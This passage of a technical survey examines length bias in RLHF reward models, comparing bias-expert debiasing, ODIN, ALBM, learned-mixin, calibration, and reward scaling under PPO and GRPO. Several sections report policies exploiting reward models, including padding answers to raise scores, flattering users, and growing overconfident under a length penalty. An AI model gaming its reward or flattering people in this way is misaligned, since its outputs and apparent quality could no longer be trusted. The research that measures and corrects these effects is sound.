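Worked steps are easier to test, because a mathematical solution has a correct answer. When Zheng and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' method to pick the best of 16 solutions, the chosen solutions were 8% to 16% shorter than those chosen by an ordinary reward model. On MATH500, the harder of the two problem sets, accuracy rose by 1.0 point for solutions written by Llama 3 70B but fell from 37.0% to 34.5% and from 30.4% to 28.6% for those by two smaller models. The shorter solutions probably did not cause these drops, because a simple length penalty picked solutions of almost the same length from the smaller models and scored 37.6% and 30.0%. The main expert seems instead to have judged the steps less well.

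Li and colleagues' policies show no consistent loss on worked answers either. Compared with an ordinary reward model, Shen and colleagues' method lowered the two policies' GSM8K accuracy by 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points. On the programming test HumanEval, one policy solved three fewer of the 164 problems and the other solved four more. The plain length penalty lowered the first policy's GSM8K accuracy much more, from 84.6% to 76.0%.

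## Finding bias that remains through correlated features

A main expert can penalize length that an answer needs and still reward part of the bias that the length expert was supposed to remove. People who skim two answers may pick the one that looks more thorough. Lists, headings and technical terms can make an answer look thorough, as length can, but a length expert doesn't measure them. Bias can also remain because the length expert fits the wrong curve to the effect of length, or because training without the length shortcut makes another shortcut more useful.

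### A straight line through a curved bias

In the earlier example, where the length bias levels off 1 SD from the average, a correlation penalty like ODIN's fits a straight line that removes about 0.205 per SD. An answer 1 SD longer than average has a real bias of 0.3, so 0.095 of it, nearly a third, stays in the main expert. For an answer 2 SD longer than average, the bias is still 0.3 but the line removes 0.41, which is 0.11 too much.

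Although the correlation with length is zero, a plot of average score against length would show the remaining bias as a bump about 1 SD above the average. Real biases may well have this shape, since FiMi-RM's fitted curve also rises steeply and then flattens. In principle, penalties on mutual information avoid this error because mutual information reflects curved relations as well as straight ones.

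### List items as a stand-in

The invented example needs only one more feature to show how a stand-in survives. Let n be the difference in the number of list items, in SD, and let it have a correlation of 0.6 with length. At a given length, answers with more list items are no better than others, but people favor them by 0.2 per SD. Their choices now follow

q + 0.3l + 0.2n

An answer that is 1 SD longer has 0.6 SD more list items on average, so an expert that sees only length learns 0.5l + 0.3l + 0.12l = 0.92l. The main expert is left with

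q + 0.3l + 0.2n − 0.92l = q − 0.62l + 0.2n

All of the list bias remains. The table shows how much the score changes when someone edits an answer without changing its quality, so every row would be zero for a correct reward model.

| Edit at constant quality | Ordinary reward model | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD of padding, no new list items | +0.30 | −0.62 |
| 1 SD of padding with the usual 0.6 SD of list items | +0.42 | −0.50 |
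| 1 SD more list items, same length | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 SD more list items, 0.3 SD shorter | +0.11 | +0.39 |

In the last row, a writer has turned paragraphs into short bullet points. The main expert rewards this change more than three times as much as the ordinary reward model does, because it rewards both the list format and the brevity.

Correlations would hide the problem. If the noise in quality has an SD of 1, the ordinary model's score has a correlation of 0.50 with list items, and the main expert's has 0.13. Adding a list changes both scores by the same amount, but someone comparing the correlations would conclude that three quarters of the list bias had gone. The correlation fell only because longer answers, which contain more list items, no longer score higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting one feature's term from a reward leaves the joint regression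 coefficients of all the other features unchanged.

Real reward models respond to such stand-ins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models preferred the version with more list structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and for jargon, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness and jargon are therefore more worrying stand-ins than lists, though they are harder to count.

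There is less evidence on reward models trained with a bias expert. Shen and colleagues reported the correlation between score and length before and after product-of-experts training.

| Reward model built on | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.39 → 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.15 |

Between 61% and 92% of the rank correlation with length remained. It could come from length itself or from features correlated with it, and some of the higher reward for longer answers may be deserved. A little under half of the growth in the length of the Alpaca policy's answers also remained, on both the HH and rm-static prompts. The main expert still rewarded something that made answers longer, but without edited answers we can't tell whether it was content or superficial features.

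### When another shortcut gains

Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut in an image classifier can make it rely more on another, and named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theory of why some errors increase in a linear classifier whose training examples carry several shortcuts. The designer randomizes some of these shortcuts so that they no longer predict the label.

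The same effect can occur when a reward model compares two answers. Suppose quality favors the better answer by 1.0 in log-odds, being longer adds 0.6, and having a list adds 1.2. If the better answer is longer but only its rival has a list, the model's margin is 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and it chooses correctly. Without the length shortcut, the margin is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and it chooses wrongly. The weight on lists hasn't changed, but length no longer offsets it. When the better answer is shorter and only its rival has a list, the margin improves from −0.8 to −0.2, and Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst such group never falls.

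In simulations, 98.4% of the losses that the theory predicted occurred. Only 35% occurred when the designer randomized the shortcut in half of the training examples, so a partial correction may not show the effect. A main expert that makes more errors on pairs where the worse answer has a list doesn't necessarily rely more on lists. A tester can find out by adding a list to an otherwise unchanged answer and comparing how much the main expert's score changes with how much the ordinary reward model's does.

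The main expert's reliance on another shortcut can also actually grow during training. A bias expert should make this less likely than removing length from the data would, because it still supplies the part of the prediction that comes from length, so the main expert doesn't need a substitute. The exception is pairs in which the shorter answer won. These produce the largest gradients, so if those shorter answers often had tidy lists, the main expert will quickly learn to reward lists. Nobody appears to have measured this in a reward model trained with a bias expert.

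Reinforcement learning adds another way for a shortcut to gain, even if the reward model treats it exactly as before. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simple case with a linear reward and normally distributed features. If a correction lowers the reward's coefficient on length by a, the trained policy's average on another feature changes by

−ρa / β

compared with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. Here ρ is the correlation between that feature and length in the starting policy's answers, with both measured in SD, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. In the list example the coefficient on length falls by 0.92. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the policy's list items rise by only 0.13 SD instead of 0.68. The sign reverses for features that go with short answers, which become more common. Confidence is a likely case, because a writer who drops the caveats produces a shorter and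 more confident answer.

Lamparth and colleagues observed this with a plain length penalty in place of a bias expert. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy dropped from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but stayed the same on multiple-choice questions.

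Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Over-correction may explain some of the lost accuracy, since shorter answers leave the model less room to work out a fact. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none of the evaluations had measured the trained policy's confidence.

A reward model that penalizes length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

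### A bias that can be read and a bias that moves the reward

A tester can also look for leftover bias inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a text from the network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used linear probes on BERT classifiers, some trained normally and some with a bias expert. In one test, they trained the probe to predict whether the first sentence of a pair contained every word of the second, which is the overlap shortcut in MNLI.

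A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how hard the property was to extract from the activations, so they also measured compression. The probe learns from the examples in growing blocks and predicts each new block's labels before training on it. The better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to encode the labels. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with it. A value near 1 means the activations hardly help, and a high value means the property is easy to extract.

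| Classifier trained on MNLI | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on pairs that defy the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Bias expert given overlap features, trained jointly | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Small bias expert, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Small bias expert, trained jointly | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |

The debiased classifiers' predictions relied less on overlap, but overlap had become easier to read from their activations. The last row is closest to Shen and colleagues' design and has the highest compression.

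The pattern is weaker elsewhere. With SNLI, compression for the same three designs rose only from 4.6 to between 4.9 and 5.0, which is within the variation between runs. Two other debiasing methods lowered compression while still improving accuracy on the difficult pairs. In six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut that Mendelson and Belinkov compared, the methods that improved accuracy most on the difficult pairs also tended to make the bias easiest to read. However, each correlation covers only six to eight models.

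The result is understandable because a network has to detect a feature to discount it. The main expert in the list example can't subtract 0.62l unless it represents length. Mendelson and Belinkov say that a more readable bias isn't necessarily bad. They also found that negation words had become easier to read in some classifiers whose accuracy on difficult examples hadn't improved, so readability and accuracy can change separately.

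The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations. If length is encoded along a direction orthogonal to these weights, a probe can read it perfectly even though it doesn't affect the score. ODIN is built this way, with a length head that has to read length from the same activations the quality head uses. Finding length in those activations with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the quality head rewards it.

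The correction that Fein and colleagues use can test whether the reward depends on a readable direction. For length, they average the last-layer activations over padded answers, subtract the average over unpadded ones and scale the result to unit length, which gives a direction p. They then remove each answer's component along p. If h is the vector of activations and w the vector of last-layer weights, this changes the score by

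−(w·p)(h·p)

The first factor is how much the reward depends on the bias, and the second is how well a probe can read the bias. If w·p is zero, the bias doesn't change the score, however well a probe can read it.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, none trained with a bias expert, for five biases. They found all five, but removing a direction helped with only some.

| Bias | What they found | Effect of removing a direction |
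|---|---|---|
| Length | One older model favored padding; several newer ones punished it | Much weaker in both directions |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounded unsure | Weaker in all five models |
| Position of an option in a list | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions | Weaker in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | Models sided with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | No gain without losing useful agreement |
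| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles | The researchers argue that one direction can't capture it |

The figures for agreement cover only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. Bias toward agreement is hard to correct with this method because agreeing with the user is sometimes right, and the activations apparently don't separate deserved agreement from flattery.

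Removing a direction inside the network can also over-correct, because the direction may carry useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for low, medium and high stated confidence. For the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, the rank correlation between the confidence it preferred and the correctness of its choice fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each component left the correlation at 0.35.

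The hedging result also helps predict which features might carry a length bias. Caveats could, because they lengthen an answer, but these reward models already penalized them. A main expert that also penalizes length would probably discourage caveats further.

### The procedure

1. List the candidate stand-ins. Start with features that rise with length in the training pairs, such as list items, headings, bold text, examples, repeated points, jargon and vague claims. Add those that may fall with length, especially stated confidence and agreement with the user. Some counts depend on length mechanically, since a ten-word answer can't contain twenty list items, so it helps to record whether an answer has a list at all as well as how many items it has.

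2. Regress the main expert's score on all of them together, with length included as a curve. First subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the features, because reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. In the invented example, a regression on list items alone gives 0.13, while a joint regression gives the correct 0.20. It also gives −0.12 for length, although the true effect is −0.62, because quality rises with length and is missing from the regression. The coefficients are therefore leads to follow up and not yet measurements of bias. They also become imprecise when features nearly coincide: a correlation of 0.6 between two features widens the standard errors by 25%, and one of 0.95 more than triples them.

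3. Edit each suspicious feature alone, and score both versions with the main expert and an ordinary reward model. People should judge the same pairs. If they are indifferent and the main expert's score still rises by as much as the ordinary model's, the bias expert has left that bias untouched. Measure the other features again after every edit. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the sample edit meant to lengthen a sentence about exercise also added technical terms and new facts, so a higher score for it could have several causes.

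4. Repeat the regression and the edits on answers that the policy writes during training. Lamparth and colleagues show that a linear reward has the same coefficients on any set of answers, but a real reward model isn't linear, and the policy moves toward answers that were rare in the preference data. Save the policy at several points, give each version the same prompts, and compare its average on every listed feature with that of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. If list items or confidence keep rising while people see no improvement, the reward is leaking through them. A clean result covers only the features on the list, so people should also read some of the highest-scoring answers and add whatever new habits they notice.

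## Setting the reward scale for reinforcement learning

A main expert can rank answers well and still give reinforcement learning rewards that are too large or too small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. When the main expert is trained with a bias expert, this applies only to the sum of the two experts' score gaps. Once the bias expert is removed, a gap of 1 in the main expert's scores may correspond to a preference of 60% or 90%.

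The error in the main expert's scale depends on what the bias expert has learned. A bias expert whose only input is length gives two equally long answers the same score, so the main expert has to supply the full log-odds on such pairs, and its scale comes out right. A bias expert that takes the text as input can also learn part of the quality signal. If it learns 40% of that signal, the main expert's score gaps between answers are only 60% as large as they should be. When the two experts are trained jointly, their score gaps can also have opposite signs, which makes the main expert's gaps too large.

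The correlation penalty in *ODIN* doesn't set the scale directly, because doubling or halving every score leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. It helps indirectly, since the closer the length head's correlation with length is to 1, the less that head can contribute to the score difference between equally long answers.

Some published scores suggest that the reward scale can be too large or too small. Shen and colleagues scored the same answers with ordinary reward models and with main experts. On the rm-static prompts, PPO with an ordinary reward model raised the Alpaca policy's average score by 0.34 on the ordinary LLaMA reward model and by 0.61 on the LLaMA main expert. The gains were 0.33 on the ordinary BLOOMZ reward model and 0.20 on the BLOOMZ main expert. These averages reflect real disagreement about the answers as well as scale, so they don't measure scale alone. Shen and colleagues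 also report that their method separates the scores of chosen and rejected answers more widely, which they attribute to a better grasp of what people want. But accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points in their BLOOMZ ablation, so the wider separation may partly reflect scale.

### How the scale changes the policy

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty:

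π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting policy, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Z cancels when we compare two answers, so the new odds of one answer over the other are the starting odds times exp(gap / β), where gap is the difference between their rewards. The reward appears only as r / β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

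Suppose the starting policy gives the better of two answers 20% of the time and the worse one 80%, for odds of 0.25. With a correct reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and the better answer's probability rises to 65%. If the main expert's gap is only 0.5, the factor is exp(1), or 2.7, and the probability rises to 40%. The policy still gives the worse answer more often, although the main expert ranks the two correctly. Halving β to 0.25 brings the probability back to 65%.

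A single scale factor can't correct an error that depends on length. The table adds the over-corrected main expert from the earlier example, q − 0.5l. In both columns, the better answer is 1.0 higher in quality and starts with a probability of 20%. The entries are score gaps, with the better answer's final probability in brackets.

| Reward | Better answer is 1 SD longer | Better answer is 1 SD shorter |
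|---|---|---|
| Correct, q | 1.0 (65%) | 1.0 (65%) |
| Half scale, 0.5q | 0.5 (40%) | 0.5 (40%) |
| Half scale, then doubled | 1.0 (65%) | 1.0 (65%) |
| Over-corrected, q − 0.5l | 0.5 (40%) | 1.5 (83%) |
| Over-corrected, then doubled | 1.0 (65%) | 3.0 (99%) |

The two faults can't be told apart on prompts that need long answers, where doubling the scores seems to fix both. On other prompts, doubling the over-corrected scores makes an existing error much worse.

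In practice, β is far smaller than 0.5. Shen and colleagues used 0.05, and the PPO runs in *ODIN* used 0.0025 to 0.02. At 0.05, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about 485 million, and training stops long before the policy reaches that point. The formula therefore shows which way a wrong scale pushes the policy, but not how far the policy moves in a short run.

A reward scale that is too small can look like successful debiasing. When *ODIN* raised β without clipping the rewards, answers lengthened less, but the policy also stayed closer to its starting point and GPT-4 judged it less favorably. Shrunken scores from the main expert should have the same effect. Shorter answers are better evidence of successful debiasing when the policies being compared have the same KL divergence from the starting model.

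### Rewards that lie too close together

Small gaps between scores can also slow training. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary among the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Halving all scores divides the variance by four, which raises this minimum time by 59%. The theorem assumes plain gradient ascent with tiny steps. Adaptive optimizers rescale their updates, which should cancel much of the effect of multiplying all scores by a constant, so the ratio of reward to KL penalty probably matters more in practice.

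In their experiments, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a strong reward model, in place of human judgment, as the true reward. One of the test rewards ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to answers the policy was likely to give, with a variance of 0.111. The true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, including one that had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. A constant factor doesn't explain this difference, because they first put all the reward models on a common scale.

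After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to show the effect. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models reached their limit sooner, and true reward sometimes fell as the policy began to exploit them.

A main expert is likely to have lower variance than an ordinary reward model because it no longer rewards length. In the invented example, the variance of the score gaps is 1.64 for the ordinary model, 1.25 for the correct one and 1.0 for the over-corrected one. Some loss of variance is therefore normal, and scaling up the scores to restore it would overstate the differences in quality. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with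 another, so a developer should measure variance on answers from the policy about to be trained.

### Normalizing and clipping

Researchers usually handle an unknown scale by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, both taken over many prompts. This cancels any constant factor. Shen and colleagues normalized their scores before PPO and clipped them at 0.8, and found that scaling the reward made training much more stable. Their policies therefore can't be used to judge whether the main expert's original scale was right.

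Normalization gives a reward model that has learned almost nothing the same spread as a good one, so an equal spread is not necessarily a correct one. Normalization can also amplify leakage. In the example where people favor list items, the SD of the score gaps is 1.37 for the ordinary reward model and 1.01 for the main expert. Adding 1 SD of list items at constant length raises both scores by 0.20. After normalization, the same edit raises the reward by 0.15 with the ordinary model and 0.20 with the main expert, so at the same β the policy gains about a third more from adding lists when trained with the main expert.

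If the mean and standard deviation come from the current policy's answers, the scale also shifts during training. As the answers become more alike, the standard deviation falls, and dividing by it enlarges the differences that remain. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by estimating both numbers once on a reference set, keeping them fixed, and then clipping the normalized reward. This method was designed for combining several rewards, but a fixed conversion is just as useful for a single main expert because β keeps the same meaning throughout the run.

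Clipping replaces any reward above c with c and any reward below −c with −c. This limits how much a policy can gain from a very high score, but it also removes the differences among high-scoring answers. If the normalized scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.8 clips 42% of them, and the highest 21% all become 0.8.

*ODIN* tested reward clipping with an ordinary reward model. The PPO runs used thresholds of 2 and 4, or no clipping. Some settings improved GPT-4's evaluation of policies whose answers were about as long as at the start, but finding those settings took tuning. With ReMax, a threshold of 1 could prevent the policy from learning from its best answers. Clipping also made β matter much less for policies near the starting length, probably because the policy gains less by moving away from its starting point when rewards are capped.

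A clipping threshold that works for an ordinary reward model may not suit a main expert. If the main expert's scores have half the spread, a threshold of 2 has the same effect as a threshold of 4 had on the ordinary model's scores. The average score also matters, even though neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the formula for the best policy depends on it. With a threshold of 2, answers that score 2.5 and 3.5 both get a reward of 2, which erases the main expert's preference between them. Subtracting each prompt's average score before clipping avoids this.

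### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO normalizes separately within each prompt's group of answers, replacing each reward with

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group cancels any constant factor exactly, so a wrong overall scale does no harm. However, Vojnovic and Yun show that for large groups this division is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient β by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The KL penalty therefore becomes weak relative to the reward when the answers to a prompt have nearly equal scores. In a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the other −1 whether the gap was 3 or 0.003, so only the ranking affects the result.

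GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of answers, which can turn a slight over-correction into a strong one. For example, suppose four equally good answers have lengths 1.5 and 0.5 SD below average and 0.5 and 1.5 SD above it. A main expert that deducts 0.5 per SD of length scores them 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, and GRPO converts these scores to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A main expert that deducts only 0.05 per SD produces exactly the same advantages. With real scores, random errors would partly obscure such a small deduction, but the division amplifies those errors too.

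*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests the effect of this noise. It treats each reward as true quality plus random error, so the division does the most harm when the answers are about equally good. With a Bradley-Terry reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.74% to 52.57%, and the plain win rate from 57.01% to 61.18%. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A derivation in *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this account of noise by showing that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate doubles when its reward variance halves.

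*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the division gives some questions more weight than others, and describes a length bias in GRPO, which also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. This second division may cause some of the growth in answer length during training. Several open-source versions of PPO have a similar flaw. A developer who sees answers getting longer should check the training code before blaming the main expert.

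Not dividing by the standard deviation can hurt training that combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.33% to 0%, averaged over five runs. When each reward was normalized separately, the share was 80.66%. For a main expert used alone, subtracting the group mean and keeping one fixed scale seems safer. If there are other rewards, each needs its own scale before they are added.

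### Finding the scale from length-matched pairs

Calibration gives the fixed reward scale a meaning, which makes values of β comparable between reward models, though β still needs tuning. It can also reveal that the bias expert has learned some of the quality signal in place of the reward model.

The expected calibration error, the standard measure, is the average calibration error across groups of pairs with similar predicted probabilities, weighted by group size. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. This matters because many datasets list the chosen answer first, so a test in that order alone would include only pairs in which the first answer wins.

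Fitting the temperature to all pairs would be a mistake, because a debiased reward model should not match choices that contain the length bias. In the invented example, the correct model's gaps already measure quality exactly, but a temperature fitted to all pairs is about 0.9, which would enlarge the gaps by about a tenth. For the over-corrected model, the fitted temperature is about 1.1, which would shrink its gaps.

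On length-matched pairs a length expert contributes almost nothing, so the main expert alone should match people's choices. The tester fits one number, T, on matched pairs that neither expert trained on:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [m(A) − m(B)] / T )

A T of 1 means the scale is right. If the main expert's gaps are only 60% of the log-odds, T is 0.6, and dividing every score by 0.6 corrects them. With 2,000 matched pairs and gaps like those in the example, the 95% margin of error for T is about 12%. With 300 pairs it is about 30%, which is too large for fine adjustments.

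Fitting a second temperature for the sum of the two experts on the same pairs helps identify the cause of miscalibration. If both temperatures are equally far from 1, the cause is probably ordinary overfitting or underfitting. If the sum is well calibrated and the main expert isn't, the bias expert must be affecting comparisons between answers of equal length, so it has learned more than length.

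Neither a good temperature nor good accuracy on these pairs rules out over-correction. In the example, the ordinary, correct and over-corrected models all have a T of 1. A reward model with a good temperature can also have other biases. If people favor lists among equally long answers, a reward model that shares this preference will look well calibrated.

The tester can still check whether the same scale holds for answers of different lengths. Call the longer answer A, sort the pairs into bands by difference in length, and fit this equation in each band:

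log-odds(A chosen) = a + k · [m(A) − m(B)]

The constant a captures whatever length adds to people's choices, and k is the factor by which the main expert's gaps need to be multiplied. In the invented example, k is 1 in every band and a is 0.8 times the difference in length. If k is 1 for matched pairs but 2 for pairs with very different lengths, the main expert understates differences in quality in the second group, and no single temperature is right for both groups. This check doesn't detect over-correction either, because a doesn't separate the influence length deserved from the influence it didn't.

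### Measured calibration errors

Dropping a bias expert doesn't always harm calibration. Utama and colleagues measured the calibration of BERT classifiers on MNLI, using test sentences from the kinds of text in the training data and from other kinds.

| Training method | Calibration error, same kinds of text | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
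| Learned-mixin (learns how far to use the bias model) | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The product of experts was slightly better calibrated than ordinary training, even though the test labels contained the bias it was meant to ignore. This may be because the main model gets little gradient from easy examples and so has less opportunity to become overconfident on them. The bias model in these experiments was frozen and was given only limited features, so the results apply better to an expert given only length than to one given the text. Neither Shen and colleagues nor *ODIN* reports a calibration error.

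Reward models can have much larger calibration errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.72% for a Qwen baseline on RewardBench, and 10.62% and 5.18% for two versions of its own model. These figures are for sorting single answers into bad, normal and good, so they aren't comparable with errors on preference pairs.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four answers. It converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the link was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper leaves the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work, so it remains unknown whether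 calibrating a main expert leads to a better policy than tuning β by hand.

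## Choosing a repair

When a main expert penalizes length that answers need, putting the bias expert back restores in-distribution accuracy only by undoing the debiasing, as Utama and colleagues found with classifiers. In the invented example, the main expert scores q − 0.5l and the length expert scores 0.8l, so their sum is q + 0.3l, which is the ordinary reward model with its length bias intact.

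Returning only part of the length score can do better. If the length expert gets a weight w, the reward becomes

q − 0.5l + w · 0.8l

With w = 0.625, the two length terms cancel and leave q. Tuning w for held-out preference accuracy won't give this weight, because the held-out choices contain the same bias and favor w = 1. The weight can instead be estimated by padding responses with text that adds nothing. If the padding lowers the main expert's score by 0.5 on average and raises the length expert's by 0.8, then w should be 0.5 / 0.8. This takes no retraining, but it requires an expert whose only input is length, since one that takes the text as input would bring back whatever else it has learned. No published experiment seems to have tested this method.

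A single weight is enough if people overvalue length equally on every prompt. This is true even when some prompts need far longer answers than others, because the main expert takes both the prompt and the answer as input and can learn q for each kind of prompt. If the bias varies, the weight has to vary too. In the example, the weight should be 1 on prompts where people have no length bias and 0.25 where the bias is 0.6 per SD.

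### A weight that depends on the prompt

The method that Bu and colleagues propose, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), learns a weight for each prompt. It keeps the quality head and length head of *ODIN* and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and puts out a number g:

reward = quality score + g(prompt) · length score

The main loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to this total. Further terms train each of the first two heads separately on the human choices and apply ODIN's correlation and orthogonality penalties. All three heads stay in use during reinforcement learning, and scoring an answer takes only 0.75% longer than with an ordinary reward model.

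On WebGPT, ALBM matched people's choices on 63.2% of pairs, one point more than the ordinary reward model and about five more than ODIN. It failed on 46.6% of pairs where the rejected answer was longer and 30.5% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer, which gives a balanced accuracy of 61.5%, against 58.2% for the ordinary model. ALBM is more accurate than the ordinary model unless the longer answer is actually better in more than 61% of pairs. People chose the longer answer in 59% of pairs, and it was probably better in fewer than that, so ALBM is probably the more accurate model.

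The other tests, with two other base models and on two other datasets, were less favorable to ALBM. It was two to five points more accurate than ODIN in all of them, but it beat the ordinary reward model only on RM-static.

The policy trained with ALBM wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, 22 more than with ODIN and 33 fewer than with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy beat the ordinary model's policy on 40% of the "length-sensitive" prompts and lost on 30%. On the "length-neutral" prompts, it won 34% and lost 26%. If there were 50 prompts of each kind, as the rounding suggests, it had 37 wins and 28 losses in total, a difference that could be due to chance.

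When g returns part of the length score, the policy can again raise its reward by writing longer answers. It can't change g, which depends only on the prompt, but training pushes the length score toward a perfect correlation with token count, so every added token still raises the reward wherever g is positive. The main loss also doesn't train g to separate needed length from bias, because human choices reflect both. In the invented example, the loss is lowest when the total is q + 0.3l, where g has returned the whole length score. Bu and colleagues found that length had grown less at the single training step they measured, but one measurement can't show whether it would stop growing.

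A re-test by Zheng and colleagues adds to the worry. For each problem, they pooled eight original solutions with eight copies that they had lengthened without changing the content. A process reward model trained with ALBM picked solutions that were 9% to 20% longer than those picked by the ordinary one, and average accuracy fell by 0.3, 4.4 and 3.9 points for the three models that wrote the solutions. This is weak evidence about ALBM's normal use, because it was designed for whole answers, not steps of a proof. Still, anyone who adopts it should run the padding test separately on prompts with high and low g. Capping the length term at the length reached by good answers to similar prompts would limit how much padding can raise the reward, though this too is untested.

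### Letting training decide how much the expert counts

Learned-mixin, the variant that Clark and colleagues devised for classifiers, also learns a weight, but uses it only in training. For a preference pair the combined score gap would be

[m(A) − m(B)] + g · [b(A) − b(B)]

where g comes from the main model's own activations and can't be negative. Afterward both g and the bias expert go, and the main expert scores alone.

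Learned-mixin repairs one kind of over-correction. Suppose some prompts ask for a one-sentence answer. A length expert that doesn't take the prompt as input still predicts that the longer answer will win, so the main expert has to learn to cancel that prediction. When the length expert is removed, the cancellation remains as an extra penalty on length. With learned-mixin, training can reduce the length expert's influence on those prompts instead.

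Clark and colleagues' synthetic task has this structure, with a second marker that showed when the first was random. The learned weight was 0.00 when the first marker was random and 1.91 otherwise. When the main model was used alone on the random cases, it no longer penalized the class that the first marker indicated, and gave it an average probability of 34.5%. On a test set with random markers, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product and 78.9% for a model trained without the bias.

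Learned-mixin doesn't help when length and quality go together throughout the data. In the invented example, the main expert becomes

q + (0.3 − 0.8g) · l

and the loss is the same for every g. The right value is 0.375, but nothing in training leads there. At g = 0 the main expert is an ordinary reward model. Clark and colleagues came close to this on a reading test with misleading extra sentences, where the average weight was 0.13 and the main model scored 42.3, no better than without debiasing (42.5).

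To fix this, they penalize the entropy of the weighted bias prediction, because entropy is low only when the prediction is confident. With the penalty, the average weight rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.8, but the score on ordinary test data fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They had no suitable development data, so they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, which probably inflated the gain somewhat.

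The entropy penalty could do harm with a length expert, because it always pushes g up. At g = 2, the main expert in the example would be left with q − 1.3l. A designer who uses learned-mixin on preference pairs should record g during training and use padding tests to set the penalty's strength.

### Softening the targets

A main expert can also lose ability because the bias expert leaves it too little gradient on the pairs that length predicts well. Confidence regularization, from Utama and colleagues, keeps a training signal on every example. First, an ordinary model, the teacher, trains on the data. Then the bias expert's probability for the correct label, β, sets how far to soften the teacher's probabilities p for that example:

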